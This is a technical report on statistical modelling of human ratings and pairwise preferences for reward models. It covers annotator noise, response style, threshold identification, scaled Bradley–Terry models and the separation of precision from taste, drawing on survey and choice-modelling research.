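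The assumed shape of F also affects conclusions about spread. Under a logistic distribution, the same two proportions imply a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2. A skewed distribution can make a larger difference, as in the soup-tasting data, where it removed the evidence for unequal scales. With three categories, any two-parameter distribution with unrestricted support fits each group perfectly, so we can't use the ratings to choose between shapes.

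Finally, the ratings must not be concentrated in an end category. With the same thresholds, a response with a location of 3 and a scale of 1 gets about 93% 5s, and so does a response with a location of 4.5 and a scale of 2. Out of 100 ratings, the first should receive six 4s and perhaps one lower rating, and the second four 4s and two lower ratings. If a couple of annotators chose 3 instead of 4, the estimated scale could therefore double and the estimated location could rise by 1.5. This close to the top category, the two-threshold calculation needs about eight times as many ratings as in the previous example to estimate σ with the same relative precision.

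If the ceiling leaves only two categories in use, the problem is the same as with yes/no ratings. Other patterns of unused categories give extreme variance estimates. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2014) gives an example in which people report their happiness in three categories. If 55% choose the lowest and 45% the highest, the estimated variance is infinite, because no normal distribution with a finite variance leaves the middle category empty. If the other 45% choose the middle category instead, the estimated variance is close to zero.

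Another of their examples shows a risk of using the location as a reward. In each of two groups, 55% of people are "not too happy". In group A, 25% are "pretty happy" and 20% are "very happy", while in group B, 30% are "pretty happy" and 15% are "very happy". Group A's answers are better by any scoring of the categories. However, with normal distributions and shared thresholds at 0 and 1, group A's estimated mean is −0.18 and group B's is −0.14. The extra "very happy" answers raise group A's estimated spread, and because most of its members are below the lower threshold, a larger spread puts its estimated mean further below that threshold.

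Bond and Lang note that such reversals arise with normal and logistic distributions when the median answer is in an end category. For a capable language model, the median rating may often be in the top category. Reversing the categories gives two responses that 55% of annotators rate "good". The first has 30% "fair" and 15% "poor", and the second has 25% "fair" and 20% "poor". The second has more "poor" ratings but a higher estimated location, 1.18 against 1.14. This happens because the model assumes a symmetric distribution, so a long lower tail implies an equally long upper tail, which the ratings can't show because "good" is the top category.

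### Noise or response style?

An annotator whose ratings are often 1 or 5 may be noisy. But the annotator may also judge as consistently as anyone else and simply have thresholds that are closer together, so that modest differences in quality lead to extreme ratings. For an annotator with a noise level of σ, the probability of a rating of k or lower is F((θ_k − μ)/σ), as before. For one who has ordinary noise but stretches the thresholds by a factor t, it is

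$$P = F(t\theta_k - \mu)$$

When σ = 1/t, the two formulas have the same threshold terms, since θ_k/σ = tθ_k, but the response term is tμ in the first and μ in the second. The table compares an annotator with σ = 2 to one whose thresholds are half as far apart as usual (t = 0.5). Errors are normal, and the usual thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Location of the response | Noisy annotator: P(1), P(5) | Close thresholds: P(1), P(5) |
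|---|---|---|
| −2 | .60, .04 | .89, .003 |
| 0 | .23, .23 | .23, .23 |
| 2 | .04, .60 | .003, .89 |

The two annotators' ratings of the middling response are indistinguishable. Their ratings of the other two responses differ. The annotator with close thresholds almost always gives the bad response a 1 and the good one a 5, while the noisy annotator sometimes rates the bad response above the good one. Treating the annotator with close thresholds as noisy would give less weight to labels that rank responses as reliably as anyone's.

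This comparison works because both annotators rate the same three responses. If they had rated different ones, the ratings from the annotator with close thresholds would look exactly like those of a noisy annotator who received responses at −4, 0 and 4. Annotators therefore need common responses. In principle, two of different quality are enough to separate noise, stretched thresholds and severity, but an annotator normally rates each response once, so estimating the probabilities requires many.

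Random assignment only partly substitutes for having annotators rate the same responses. It gives every annotator responses of the same average quality, so a low average rating indicates severity. But how often each annotator uses each category isn't enough, alone, to separate noise from stretching. If quality varies normally between responses with a standard deviation of 1, an annotator with σ = 2 and one with t = 0.63 use the categories equally often. This is a problem for PRISM, where no two participants scored the same response. In HelpSteer2, annotators are linked mainly through chains of colleagues who rated the same items.

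Survey researchers have the same difficulty, since nobody can observe another person's happiness directly. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, describes an established remedy called anchoring vignettes. Researchers ask everyone to rate the same descriptions of hypothetical people, then use those ratings to adjust for differences in how respondents use the scale. A feedback project could do the same by including a fixed set of responses in every annotator's workload.

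Another approach uses additional measurements. In *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification*, Oparina and Srisuma (2019) used separate measures of mental state and neuroticism to analyse life satisfaction in a survey of 35,000 British households. They concluded that women overreport their satisfaction relative to men. Their method requires the two measures to be independent of each other and of the reported answer once true satisfaction is known, and they acknowledge that this can't be tested.

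Mean ratings can still be useful when annotators have different response styles. Goff proves that a difference in some feature of the responses moves mean ratings in the same direction as latent judgements if two conditions hold: the feature is unrelated to how annotators use the scale, and it moves everyone's latent judgement in the same direction. Random assignment can satisfy the first condition, but a change in spread violates the second because it raises some impressions and lowers others. This is why, in the earlier example, a worse response could have a higher mean rating than a noisier one.

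### Testing whether groups share thresholds

Scales with four or more categories have spare proportions, which allow a partial test of whether groups share thresholds. In an empirical appendix to their journal article *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2018) fit a separate ordered probit to each group, setting the first two thresholds to 0 and 1 and estimating the rest. They compare this with a location-scale model in which the groups share all thresholds. With K categories and G groups, the test has (K − 3)(G − 1) degrees of freedom. They reject shared thresholds in every case they test.

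These surveys have thousands of respondents, so the test can detect differences too small to matter. But it can't detect a shift or stretch that applies equally to all of one group's thresholds, because the location and scale absorb the difference. For example, it can't detect the annotator with close thresholds in the table above. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a difference in scale is a difference in noise.

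A recent attempt to compare groups on a single question faces the same limit. Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, estimates a location and a precision (1/σ) for each country, with a penalty that grows as the countries' estimates move apart. DIF, or differential item functioning, means that people with the same underlying trait answer an item differently depending on their group. The analyst varies the penalty's strength to see which differences remain. Padgett suggests flagging a country if its precision is more than 10% from the average, or if its location differs by enough to change a probability of 50% by 10 percentage points, and then checking the confidence interval.

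The method flagged the locations of Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey over a wide range of penalties when applied to a question about happiness. It flagged Kenya and Egypt only when the penalty was weak. India had a low precision, which could mean that the question separates happy from unhappy people less well there, or that Indians' answers are more varied. Indonesians might be happier than others or might just tend to give higher answers. Padgett acknowledges that one question can't settle either matter, and recommends methods that use several questions wherever possible. The penalty stabilises the estimates and favours explanations with fewer differences between groups, but it adds no information about why groups differ. For human feedback, the equivalent of using more questions is having annotators rate more of the same responses.

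### Can predictors replace common items?

Analysts often have features that predict quality, such as whether a response contains a factual error. If they know that an error lowers latent quality equally for two annotators, the ratio of its estimated coefficients for the two gives the ratio of their scales, even with yes/no ratings.

Social scientists have argued about this assumption since *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) presented the promotion example described earlier. In separate logit models, each additional article raised the odds of promotion by 7.6% for men and 3.5% for women. The other coefficients were also smaller for women, at 25% to 86% of the men's values. Greater residual variation among women, due to influences missing from the model, would shrink all their coefficients at once. Allison thought this plausible because women's careers were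 more varied at the time.

Allison therefore fitted a model with the same underlying coefficients for both sexes but different scales. The women's scale was about 35% larger than the men's. Allowing all the coefficients to differ did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.13), so unequal scales could account for the whole pattern. When he let only the effect of articles differ, it was still 43% smaller for women. That difference was estimated too imprecisely to be statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that articles counted equally for both sexes.

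If every true effect were 40% smaller for women, the model would treat the whole difference as a difference in scale, however large the sample. To test whether one coefficient differs across groups, the analyst must assume that at least one other is equal, and Allison concedes that the data provide no foolproof way to choose which.

Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that Allison's method can have serious problems and should not be used routinely. He defends the broader class it belongs to, heterogeneous choice models, which allow outcomes with more than two categories and let variables other than group membership affect the scale.

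With three or more ordered categories and thresholds shared across groups, an analyst can estimate a separate scale and separate coefficients for each group, because the thresholds provide the common measure. The analyst then no longer needs Allison's assumption, here that annotators care equally about factual errors, but must assume instead that they mean the same thing by a 4. This may be no easier to defend when annotators have different response styles.

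### How fragile are the estimates?

Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, tested these models in simulations with 1,000 observations, two predictors of location and two of scale. The correctly specified ordered model performed well, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values in 95–99% of runs. The intervals for the yes/no version contained them in only 82–86%.

Small specification errors did far more damage. When Keele and Park replaced one location predictor in the ordered model with a proxy that had a correlation of 0.90 with it, every location and scale coefficient shrank by 61–72%, and the intervals never contained the true values. Replacing a scale predictor with a similar proxy shrank the location coefficients by 33%. An incomplete model of the noise can also be worse than no model of it. Leaving out a scale predictor shrank the location coefficients by about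 65%, compared with 48% for an ordinary ordered probit that ignored unequal spread.

These simulations are an extreme case. The standard deviation of the log-scale was 2.2, so an observation one standard deviation above average had a scale 87 times that of one equally far below. Annotators are unlikely to differ nearly this much, and smaller differences should produce less bias. Much of the bias was also uniform shrinkage, which matters less for a reward model because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change their ranking. With the imperfect location predictor, the ratio between the two location coefficients was about 1.35 instead of 1.5.

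The scale coefficients, however, understate differences in noise when the predictors don't fully explain quality, because the unexplained part adds noise to every observation. Ratings of language-model responses are likely to have this problem, since simple features such as length explain only part of what makes a response good. Adding a term for each response's quality would help if there are enough ratings to estimate it.

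Keele and Park also re-examined an influential 1995 study of attitudes to abortion, which had used the yes/no model to argue that people with conflicting values give more variable answers. The measure of conflict was significant for five of seven questions in the original analysis, but for three when they used bootstrapped standard errors, which come from refitting the model to resampled data. Bootstrapping is also a sensible precaution when estimating annotators' scales.

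### A scale effect can also be an interaction

The model's formula leaves room for a different interpretation. Suppose that crowdworkers have twice the scale of experts. For crowdworkers, the model divides everything by 2:

$$P(Y \le k) = F\!\left(\frac{\theta_k}{2} - \frac{x'\beta}{2}\right)$$

This formula also describes annotators who are as noisy as experts but give every feature of a response half the weight and have thresholds half as far apart. Tutz and Berger credit Rohwer (2015) and Tutz (2018) with the point that a scale effect can represent this kind of interaction, in which one variable changes the effect of others. Keele and Park make a similar point about yes/no data, where a model with unequal variances is identical to one with a constant variance and a non-linear formula for the mean.

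A scale effect is a restrictive kind of interaction because it changes all the coefficients by the same factor, which an analyst can test. If crowdworkers give half as much weight to factual errors but just as much to tone, a single scale parameter will fit badly. If all the weights fall by half, the scale model describes the pattern with one parameter instead of many. This simpler description is not evidence that crowdworkers are careless, because they may find all differences in quality less important.

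The two interpretations give the same estimated β and therefore rank any two responses in the same order. They differ in what a developer should do about the annotators. Better instructions or more time might reduce noise, but they wouldn't necessarily make annotators care more about the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

### Locations depend on the choice of latent scale

Because ratings are ordinal, they show which thresholds an impression passed but not how far apart the thresholds are in any meaningful unit, even if all annotators share thresholds and the model fits perfectly. If an analyst replaces every latent value with an increasing function of it and moves the thresholds accordingly, the predicted ratings stay the same, but the order of two latent means may change.

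Take a response A with a location of 0.4 and a scale of 1, and a response B with a location of 0.5 and a scale of 2. On the normal latent scale, B has the higher mean. Now replace each latent value Y\* with −exp(−cY\*), where c is positive. This function always rises, but each extra unit of quality adds less than the one before. The mean becomes

$$-\exp\!\left(-c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

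which falls as the spread grows. A overtakes B once c exceeds 0.067, when each unit is worth about 6.5% less than the previous one. The ratings give no reason to prefer one version of the scale to the other.

Bond and Lang showed that a transformation of this kind, or its mirror image, can reverse the order of any two normal means when the variances differ. The journal version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), applies the argument to nine areas of happiness research and reverses the standard result in each. One is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. Assuming normality, Bond and Lang found that both the mean and the spread of happiness fell as national income rose in survey data from 1973 to 2006. With the transformation above, the relationship between income and mean happiness turns positive when c exceeds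 0.68, but it is not significant at the 5% level until c reaches 2.25.

Critics reply that such reversals, though possible, may be implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, show that relabelling the answers can reverse an effect only if the effect is positive in one part of the distribution and negative in another. To reverse the effect in the Easterlin data, the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" would have to be more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". No relabelling produces a significant positive effect. Bond and Lang's method can produce one because it also allows happiness to vary with income among people who give the same answer, which Kaiser and Vendrik consider highly speculative.

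The largest test so far supports a position between the two. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) ran experiments on how people use rating scales and found only mild departures from equal spacing. They also reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 coefficients. About 60% of the results could change sign under some increasing transformation, but only about 25% could under a transformation that was plausible given the experiments. Relative sizes were less robust than signs. For example, the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income varied substantially even under plausible transformations.

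These results may not carry over to ratings of language models, since annotators' five-point scales often have written definitions that could space the categories unevenly. The finding about relative sizes is still a reason for caution, because reward models must weigh qualities such as accuracy and tone against each other.

Researchers can avoid the problem with means by comparing medians, as Oparina and Srisuma do. When F is symmetric, the location is the median, so B has the higher median, and no increasing transformation of the latent scale can reverse that order. But a median does not show how bad the worst judgements are. Reinforcement learning also averages rewards over many prompts, trading a gain on one against a loss on another, so the result depends on the spacing of the scale even if every individual score is a median.

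## What changes when the data are comparisons between two responses?

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with ratings. If response A makes a better impression than response B, any increasing rescaling of latent quality preserves that order, so the annotator's choice doesn't depend on how the scale is spaced. Annotators also don't use rating thresholds, which removes differences in response style. But thresholds set the unit of the latent scale, and without them it is harder to tell a small difference in quality from a large amount of noise.

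### Deriving the scaled Bradley–Terry model

Suppose that an annotator forms an impression of each of two responses to the same prompt:

$$U_A = r_A + b + \sigma\varepsilon_A, \qquad U_B = r_B + b + \sigma\varepsilon_B$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, b is low for severe annotators, and σ is the scale. The errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a convenient property: the difference between two such draws has a standard logistic distribution. The annotator prefers A when U_A exceeds U_B, which happens when ε_B − ε_A is less than (r_A − r_B)/σ. Writing s for 1/σ gives the scaled Bradley–Terry model:

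$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the model in this way for noise that varies between prompts.

The severity term b cancels because it shifts both impressions equally, so a severe annotator and a lenient one with the same precision make the same choices. The precision remains because noise can change which response seems better.

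The two responses in a pair may also have different spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use normal errors for this case, which gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Whatever the spreads, the response with the higher location wins more than half of the time. Mean ratings do not have this property. In the earlier example, a response with a location of 0.4 and a scale of 1 had a higher mean rating than one with a location of 0.5 and a scale of 2. In a direct comparison, annotators would choose the second response 51.8% of the time. The order is right, but the noise has made the difference hard to see.

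### Scale heterogeneity in choice modelling

Economists and marketing researchers developed a similar model to explain why some consumers choose more predictably than others. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010), the value of an option to a person is a weighted sum of its attributes, such as price and quality, plus a Gumbel error. In the simplest version, everyone has the same weights, multiplied by a factor that differs from person to person. The researchers call differences in this factor "scale heterogeneity", although in this report's terms the factor is a precision. A person with a low factor chooses almost at random, and one with a high factor almost always picks the option with the largest weighted sum.

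A more general version also lets individual weights differ between people. Fiebig and colleagues fitted both versions to ten choice experiments on subjects such as medical tests, mobile phones and holidays. In each experiment, one of the two versions beat the standard model, which has varying weights but no personal factor, on two criteria that penalise extra parameters.

The working paper by Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) also reports simulations. In one set, 79 simulated people made 32 choices each, and their log-precisions had a standard deviation of 0.89. The estimates of this standard deviation also averaged 0.89 over 20 datasets, so the method can recover differences in precision when the data come from the assumed model. The paper also allows precision to depend on covariates through an exponential, as the scale does in a location-scale ordinal model. One suggested covariate is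 how similar the options are.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply the idea to reward models. They replace the weighted sum of attributes with a reward and make precision a function of facts about the annotator, such as age. Their function is linear, so precision can be negative, which means that the annotator tends to prefer the worse response.

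### Rewards and precisions have no fixed unit

Choice probabilities depend only on the product of an annotator's precision and the reward gap between the two responses, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number c and dividing all precisions by c leaves them unchanged. For example, three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, judged by annotators with precisions of 1 and 0.5, give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with precisions of 0.5 and 0.25.

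The analyst therefore has to fix a unit, and there are several ways to do so:

- Fiebig and colleagues set the average precision to 1.
- Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, centre the rewards on zero and set their root-mean-square size to 1.
- *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which deals with adapting models to individual users, combines several rewards with non-negative weights that must sum to 1.
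- Liu, Lu and Sun include a term with a known coefficient in the formula for precision. This works only if the estimated terms can't reproduce the known one. For example, a fixed 1 achieves nothing if the formula also has a free intercept.

The choice of unit for the reward doesn't affect the fit or the ratio between two annotators' precisions, but it does affect reinforcement learning, where developers weigh the reward against the Kullback–Leibler penalty. If they double all the rewards, they must also double the penalty's coefficient, β, to get the same language model.

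Negative precisions create another ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every precision leaves their products unchanged. Three reliable annotators and one who misread the instructions would produce the same data as three who misread them and one who didn't, with all the rewards reversed. Fixing the scale of the rewards doesn't resolve this, so the analyst must also make an assumption about the sign, such as that the average annotator does better than chance. Requiring precisions to be positive avoids the problem, but the model then has to treat a consistently contrary annotator as an extremely noisy one.

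### A flexible reward model absorbs prompt-level noise

Fixing one overall unit is not enough if precision varies between prompts. Suppose that prompt x has its own precision s(x). The log-odds of preferring A are then

$$s(x)\,\big[r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big] = \tilde r(x,A) - \tilde r(x,B), \qquad \tilde r(x,y) = s(x)\,r(x,y)$$

The function r̃ assigns a number to each prompt and response, so it is also a reward function. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that learned r̃ would fit the comparisons exactly as well as a model with the true rewards and precisions. Binary comparisons therefore can't identify prompt-level noise when the reward model is flexible enough to represent r̃, no matter how many comparisons are collected. An analyst could rule out r̃ by restricting the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features with the same weights for every prompt. The estimated noise would then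 depend on that restriction, which is hard to defend for a reward model built from a large language model.

Absorption doesn't change the ranking of responses to a prompt, but it does change how far reinforcement learning moves the language model on each prompt. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the standard result that the language model maximising the RLHF objective assigns each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β}. With r̃ in place of r, a precision of 0.5 on a prompt has the same effect as doubling β for that prompt. The language model therefore stays closer to its starting point on prompts where judgements are noisy. This effect may be desirable, but it is unintended.

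If precision varies from pair to pair, the data may not fully determine even the ranking of responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who pay different amounts of attention to different pairs. With suitable attention levels, any set of rewards that ranks the more popular response higher in every pair can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. If annotators can also lean by default towards one response in each pair, regardless of its quality, any set of rewards can fit.

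The model with a separate spread for each response has a similar problem. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all locations and all spreads by the same constant leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts. A typical dataset has two responses per prompt, so the model must estimate two locations and two spreads from one probability.

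### When binary comparisons can reveal an annotator's precision

Differences in noise between annotators are easier to estimate, because several annotators can judge the same pair. Suppose one annotator would choose A 73% of the time and another 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1 and 0.5. If both annotators have the same underlying reward, each one's log-odds equal their precision multiplied by the same reward gap, so the first annotator is about twice as precise.

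Annotators usually judge a pair only once, so estimating an annotator's precision requires pooling many pairs, though annotators don't all need to judge the same ones. *ResponseRank* notes that comparisons determine relative rewards only for responses that are connected through other comparisons. Annotators must be connected in a similar way for their precisions to be compared, but two who never judged the same pair can be connected through colleagues who share pairs with both.

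If annotators share no prompts, an annotator's precision can't be distinguished from differences between prompts, and a flexible reward model can absorb it. This would happen with PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts. MultiPref is more suitable because it has four labels per pair. Its annotators supplied an average of 184 labels each. If the reward gaps were known and all equal to 1, 184 binary comparisons would estimate a precision of 1 with a standard error of about 0.17. With gaps of 0.25, the standard error would be 0.59, since even a precise annotator is close to 50% on a near-tie. Pairs with clear differences in quality are therefore the most useful for identifying noisy annotators, until the differences are so clear that almost everyone chooses correctly.

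The assumption that annotators share a common reward is partly testable. If it holds, one annotator's log-odds of preferring the first response are the same multiple of another's on every pair. If one annotator is more decisive about coding and the other about poetry, a single precision for each person can't describe the data.

### Graded comparisons restore the unit

Order the grades in a graded comparison from "B is much better" to "A is much better", and suppose that the annotator chooses one according to where the difference between the two impressions falls among a set of thresholds. This gives

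$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = F\!\left(\frac{\theta_k - (r_A - r_B)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is now the scale of the difference between the impressions. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models with the logistic version of this formula. They learn the thresholds from the data and keep σ constant. Letting σ depend on the annotator, prompt or responses turns it into a location-scale ordinal model.

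To see how thresholds help, take a pair with a reward gap of 1 and a scale of 1, and another with a gap of 2 and a scale of 2. If the errors are normal, the impression of A is better 84% of the time in both cases, so binary comparisons can't distinguish them. With thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the grades have these probabilities:

| Gap and scale | B much better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A much better |
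|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | .006 | .061 | .242 | .383 | .309 |
| 2 and 2 | .040 | .066 | .121 | .175 | .599 |

The strongest grade for A is almost twice as likely in the second case. Grades at both ends are more common and ties are rarer, because the thresholds stay the same while the differences between impressions vary more.

Letting annotators declare a tie is enough to identify the scale, provided that pairs share thresholds. In the second row, 10.6% of labels favour B and 12.1% are ties. The calculation used earlier for ratings recovers the scale of 2 and the gap of 2 from these percentages and the two thresholds around a tie. If the thresholds are unknown but symmetrical around zero, the analyst can use the width of the tie region as the unit.

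Shared thresholds also prevent a reward model from absorbing prompt-level noise into its rewards. With precision s(x), the expression inside F becomes s(x)θ_k − s(x)(r_A − r_B). The reward model can reproduce the second term by rescaling its rewards for each prompt, but the first term would require thresholds that vary between prompts.

Skewed errors complicated the analysis of the soup-tasting data, but they are less of a problem for graded comparisons than for ratings. If the errors for the two responses come independently from the same distribution, their difference has a symmetric distribution even when the errors themselves are skewed. The analyst still has to choose how heavy the tails are, and the difference may be skewed if the two responses have differently shaped error distributions.

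### The cost of relying on thresholds

Response style matters again when annotators grade how strongly they prefer one response. Suppose that cautious annotators have thresholds twice as far apart as everyone else's. If σ is 1, the probability that they give a grade of k or lower is F(2θ_k − (r_A − r_B)). A model that assumes shared thresholds can reproduce this exactly with half the scale and half the reward gap, so these annotators would appear to be unusually precise and to see only small differences in quality. This could happen with the multilingual annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference, whose labels cluster around zero.

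Overlap between annotators also helps separate their precisions from their thresholds when the data are comparisons. Stretching an annotator's thresholds changes how often they say "much better", but not which response seems better to them. If annotators have a common reward and judge the same pairs, we can therefore estimate their relative precisions from which responses they prefer, and then their thresholds from the grades. We can't do the same for prompts. If "much better" means correct rather than wrong in mathematics but modestly better in style in poetry, the model can fit this difference in meaning as a difference in noise.

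Flexible reward models can also lead analysts to underestimate annotator noise. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that training has unbounded solutions if the model can place the reward gap for every training comparison between the right thresholds and there is no penalty on large values. Multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by an ever larger constant then pushes the loss towards zero, and this scaling is equivalent to shrinking the noise towards zero. A reward model that has memorised its training labels will therefore make the annotators look almost perfectly consistent. An analyst can avoid this by estimating noise from the model's predictions for prompts outside its training data.

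Khorasani and colleagues do this for a language model trained directly on preferences. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five preliminary models, each on four of the groups, so every comparison gets a predicted reward gap from a model that did not train on its prompt. A small network then learns a scale for each prompt from the difference between the predicted gap and a margin fixed for each grade.

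Khorasani and colleagues also prove when a prompt's scale can be identified from known margins and the model's score for each comparison, (gap − margin)/scale. The scale is identified unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between two responses' numbers. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C don't identify the scale, because the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them. If the last margin is 3, no numbers do, and the scale is identified. The theorem has limited practical use because annotators supply grades rather than scores, and most prompts in the study's training data have only one distinct pair of responses. So they don't equate their fitted scale with annotator noise. It may also reflect errors by the preliminary models, and they show that more variable response lengths can change it even when nothing else differs.

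Combining binary comparisons with ratings can also supply thresholds. Fang and colleagues add two yes/no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. Together, the labels amount to a three-category rating. They prove that the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds identify both the location and the spread. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or AI judges, with cut-offs at chosen percentiles of the scores. The resulting spread therefore depends partly on how those scorers behave and is not a pure measure of disagreement between people.

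### Can precision be separated from taste?

The strongest criticism of scale heterogeneity comes from within choice modelling. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose accept that some people choose more randomly than others, but argue that a model with random precisions and random tastes cannot separate differences in precision from differences in taste.

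Choices depend only on the product of a person's precision and that person's weights on the attributes. If precision varies, all the products rise and fall together across people. But tastes could produce the same pattern, since annotators who care a lot about accuracy may also care a lot about clarity. A model that lets the products vary and correlate freely already allows for both explanations, and splitting each product into a random precision and a random weight doesn't show which is right.

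Hess and Rose therefore think choice modellers misread the better fit of models with random precision. Multiplying a normally distributed weight by a lognormally distributed precision produces a more flexible distribution, which may fit better even if everyone is equally precise. They tested this with a Danish experiment in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between routes with different travel times and costs. With normally distributed weights, adding a random precision improved the log-likelihood by 307, a very large gain for one parameter. They also tried lognormal weights. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a separate precision can't make the distribution more flexible. The improvement fell to 3, which they attribute to simulation error.

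Hess and Train (2017) extend the criticism in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*. If a model assumes that precision is the only reason people's weights rise and fall together, its precision parameter will also capture every other source of correlation. At most, a researcher might find that the data are compatible with precision being the only source. Fiebig and colleagues concede part of this in the working paper, where they describe random weights and random precisions as two ways of specifying the same kind of heterogeneity.

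The ambiguity matters for reward models because it can change which response is better. Suppose that annotator 1's choices fit weights of 1 on accuracy and 1 on tone, and annotator 2's fit weights of 2 and 1. If they are equally precise, annotator 2 cares twice as much about accuracy as annotator 1. But annotator 2 could instead be twice as precise, with true weights of 1 and 0.5, and the choices would be identical. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two models of how income affects travel choices can be distinguished only by assuming that everyone has the same error variance.

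Suppose that a developer wants to train on the average of the annotators' true weights. The average weights on accuracy and tone are 1.5 and 1 under the first account, and 1 and 0.75 under the second. A revision that gains 2 points of accuracy and loses 2.8 points of tone therefore improves the response by 0.2 under the first account and makes it worse by 0.1 under the second. Each annotator's trade-off between accuracy and tone is the same under both accounts, because precision cancels from the ratio of two weights. Annotator 2, for example, values accuracy twice as much as tone in both. The uncertainty is about how much each annotator's view should count in the average.

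If all annotators have the same ratios between their weights, this problem disappears, because their true rewards differ only in size and any average of them ranks responses the same way. We still cannot tell whether an annotator with small products is noisy or finds all differences less important, but the answer no longer affects the ranking.

When the ratios differ, separating precision from taste requires a further assumption or another kind of data. Hess and Rose suggest three options. The first is to make precision depend on measured characteristics of the person or task instead of treating it as random. Their proof doesn't apply to such models, including location-scale models with covariates for the scale, but it does apply to those with a random scale for each annotator. They warn, however, that a measured characteristic may also pick up differences in taste. The second option is to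 add another measurement that depends on precision, such as an indicator of how engaged the person was with the task. The third is to use a value function that is non-linear in the weights, which researchers rarely do.

Graded comparisons offer a fourth option. If annotator a has precision s_a, weights w_a and thresholds that are t_a times as far apart as usual, the expression inside F for a pair with attribute differences d is

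$$s_a t_a\,\theta_k - s_a\,w_a'd$$

The data determine the products s_a t_a and s_a w_a. If all annotators have the same thresholds, so that t_a is 1, the first product gives the precision s_a, and dividing the second by s_a gives the weights w_a. If thresholds can differ, the analyst has to assume instead that annotators are equally precise or that their weights have the same overall size.

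## Is the estimated spread carelessness, taste or ambiguity?

An analyst can't tell from a large estimated scale whether annotators were careless, had different tastes or understood the prompt differently. The remedy depends on the cause. A clearer prompt would reduce ambiguity, but if tastes differ, the developer has to decide whose taste the reward model should follow. To find the cause, the analyst needs to know who rated each response and whether anyone rated the same response twice.

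### Four sources of spread

Suppose that annotator a rates response i on occasion t. We can split the latent impression into five parts:

$$Y^*_{ait} = \mu_i + b_a + d_{ai} + h_{ai} + e_{ait}$$

As before, μ_i is the quality of the response and b_a reflects the annotator's severity. Taste, d_ai, is the annotator's stable like or dislike of something about this response, such as its length. The reading, h_ai, is the effect of how the annotator understood the prompt. For example, someone who takes a question about Mercury to be about the planet will give a low rating to a good answer about the metal. Within-annotator noise, e_ait, changes from one occasion to the next.

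If the parts are independent, their variances add. Suppose severity has a variance of 0.2, taste 0.3, readings 0.1 and within-annotator noise 0.4. The ratings of one response by randomly chosen annotators then have a latent variance of 1, of which carelessness can explain at most 40%.

Other fields use similar divisions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labels of any kind into item difficulty, the annotator's tendencies, their own interpretation of the item, and situational noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies the terms of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein to cancer treatment. An oncologist who always outlines larger target areas than colleagues do contributes "level noise", which corresponds to severity. "Pattern noise" is inconsistency in how doctors handle particular cases, including "occasion noise" from passing causes such as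 fatigue.

Within-annotator noise can come from ambiguous prompts as well as carelessness. A careful person may read an ambiguous prompt one way on Monday and another on Thursday, and the change counts as noise in the formula.

### Which rating designs separate the sources?

Suppose we could observe latent impressions directly. When two people rate the same response, half the average squared difference between their impressions equals the whole spread, 1.0 in the example. When one person rates the same response twice, quality, severity, taste and reading cancel, so the same calculation gives the within-annotator noise, 0.4. Comparing annotators' averages over many shared responses gives the variance of severity, 0.2. The remaining 0.4 is the combined variance of taste and reading.

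| Design | What it separates | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per response | Nothing | Quality and all four sources |
| Several annotators per response, different people each time | Quality from total spread | All four sources (1.0) |
| The same annotators rate every response once | Severity (0.2) | Taste, reading and noise (0.8) |
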